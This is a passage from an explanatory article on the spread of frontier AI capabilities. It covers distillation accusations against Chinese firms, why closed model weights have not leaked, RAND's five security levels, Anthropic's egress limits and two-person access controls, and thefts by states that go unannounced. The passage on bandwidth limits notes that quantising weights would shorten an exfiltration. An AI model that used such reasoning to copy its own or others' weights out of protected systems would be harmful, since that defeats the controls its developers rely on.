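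If the average answer was 1,000 tokens long, 16 million exchanges would come to 16 billion tokens. That is about a hundred times as much as the Berkeley team used, but only about 1 per cent of the text Meta used to train its largest LLaMA model. The Chinese companies could therefore have used the answers to teach their models a good deal about programming or using tools, but they would still have had to do nearly all of the basic training themselves.

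If Anthropic is right about Moonshot, some of what Claude can do may have reached the public through the Kimi models, even though Claude's weights stayed private. Nobody outside the two companies can say how much, because provenance tests can't detect distillation. Anthropic can't take back the answers it has already sent. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation.

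Open models can also be distilled, and their developers can't prevent it by closing users' accounts. Siegler suggested, without offering evidence, that DeepSeek may have distilled Llama, in which case Meta would have helped a competitor overtake it.

### Whether a leading closed model has leaked since 2023

There is no public sign that anyone has released the weights of a GPT, Claude or Gemini model sold as a closed service. The two notable leaks of language models since LLaMA were Miqu, an old model, and Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta was about to publish.

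One reason is that fewer outsiders get the files than with LLaMA and Miqu, since companies sell their leading closed models as hosted services.

The size of current models would also make a leak less useful. A server with eight 80 GB GPUs has 640 GB of GPU memory, so just loading the 1.56 TB of Kimi K3 takes three such servers. Most people don't need to buy these machines because hosting companies do, and Willison found seven providers offering K3 through OpenRouter on the day Moonshot released it. A reputable company would not openly host a stolen copy of Claude, so at first only organisations with their own data centres could use one. Hobbyists might do better to wait, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home graphics card catch up with the best closed models within about a year.

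### How companies protect weights

In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published a report on securing model weights that described 38 ways of attacking them and proposed five levels of security. A company at the first level can stop amateurs, and a company at the second can stop professional hackers looking for easy targets. The third level protects against criminal groups and dishonest employees. The fourth is meant to withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and the fifth is meant to withstand those states' top-priority operations, which RAND imagined involving up to a thousand people and a budget of $1 billion. RAND thought that no company could reach the fifth level at the time, and that reaching it would need government help.

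Some companies have since made commitments of this kind. In February 2025, Google DeepMind tied its security recommendations to RAND's levels, with higher levels as models become more dangerous. That May, Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic aimed them mainly at non-state attackers and said it had not designed them to stop the most sophisticated attackers, such as states with a serious programme for stealing weights.

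Anthropic limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold its models' weights. Ordinary answers are short text and need little bandwidth, while a thief has to copy the whole file. At 10 megabits per second, copying a file as large as Kimi K3 would take about two weeks, which gives the company time to notice. A thief who managed to quantise the weights first would need less time. Anthropic also requires a second person to approve access to the weights, so that one employee can't steal them alone.

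Outside assessments have been less reassuring. Gladstone AI, an American consulting firm, concluded in April 2025 that existing AI data centres were vulnerable to espionage by a determined state. Attacks have also become cheaper since RAND wrote its report. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, had turned newly published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update. RAND's estimates of what an attacker can do on a given budget may therefore now be too low.

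### Thefts that nobody would announce

The lack of leaks is weaker evidence of good security than it seems, because the most capable thieves have little reason to publish. An intelligence agency that stole a leading model could run it on its own computers and keep its advantage. If it posted the file, others would get the model too, and the victim would start investigating how it was stolen.

Known cases of theft from AI companies fit this pattern. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI computers while he was secretly working with Chinese firms. The files were not model weights, but he had taken them to use rather than publish. Companies don't always announce break-ins either. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from staff discussions.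 OpenAI told its employees that April, but the public learned of it only in July 2024, from the New York Times. According to the newspaper, the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models.

American companies can test whether an open model was built directly from their stolen weights, even if the theft was never disclosed. Anthropic, for example, could download a Chinese company's open model and run a provenance test against Claude's weights. It has publicly accused the three Chinese companies of distillation, not of stealing weights. But a provenance test would not detect the theft if the thief kept the stolen model private and published only a student model trained on its outputs. The thief would also not need Claude accounts, which Anthropic could notice and close.

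If a prankster, an activist or a careless business partner had a copy of a leading model, they would probably have posted it or lost control of it by now, as happened with LLaMA and Miqu. The absence of such a leak is therefore fairly good evidence that few such people have had a copy. It is hardly any evidence that states lack copies, because they would behave the same way in public with or without them.
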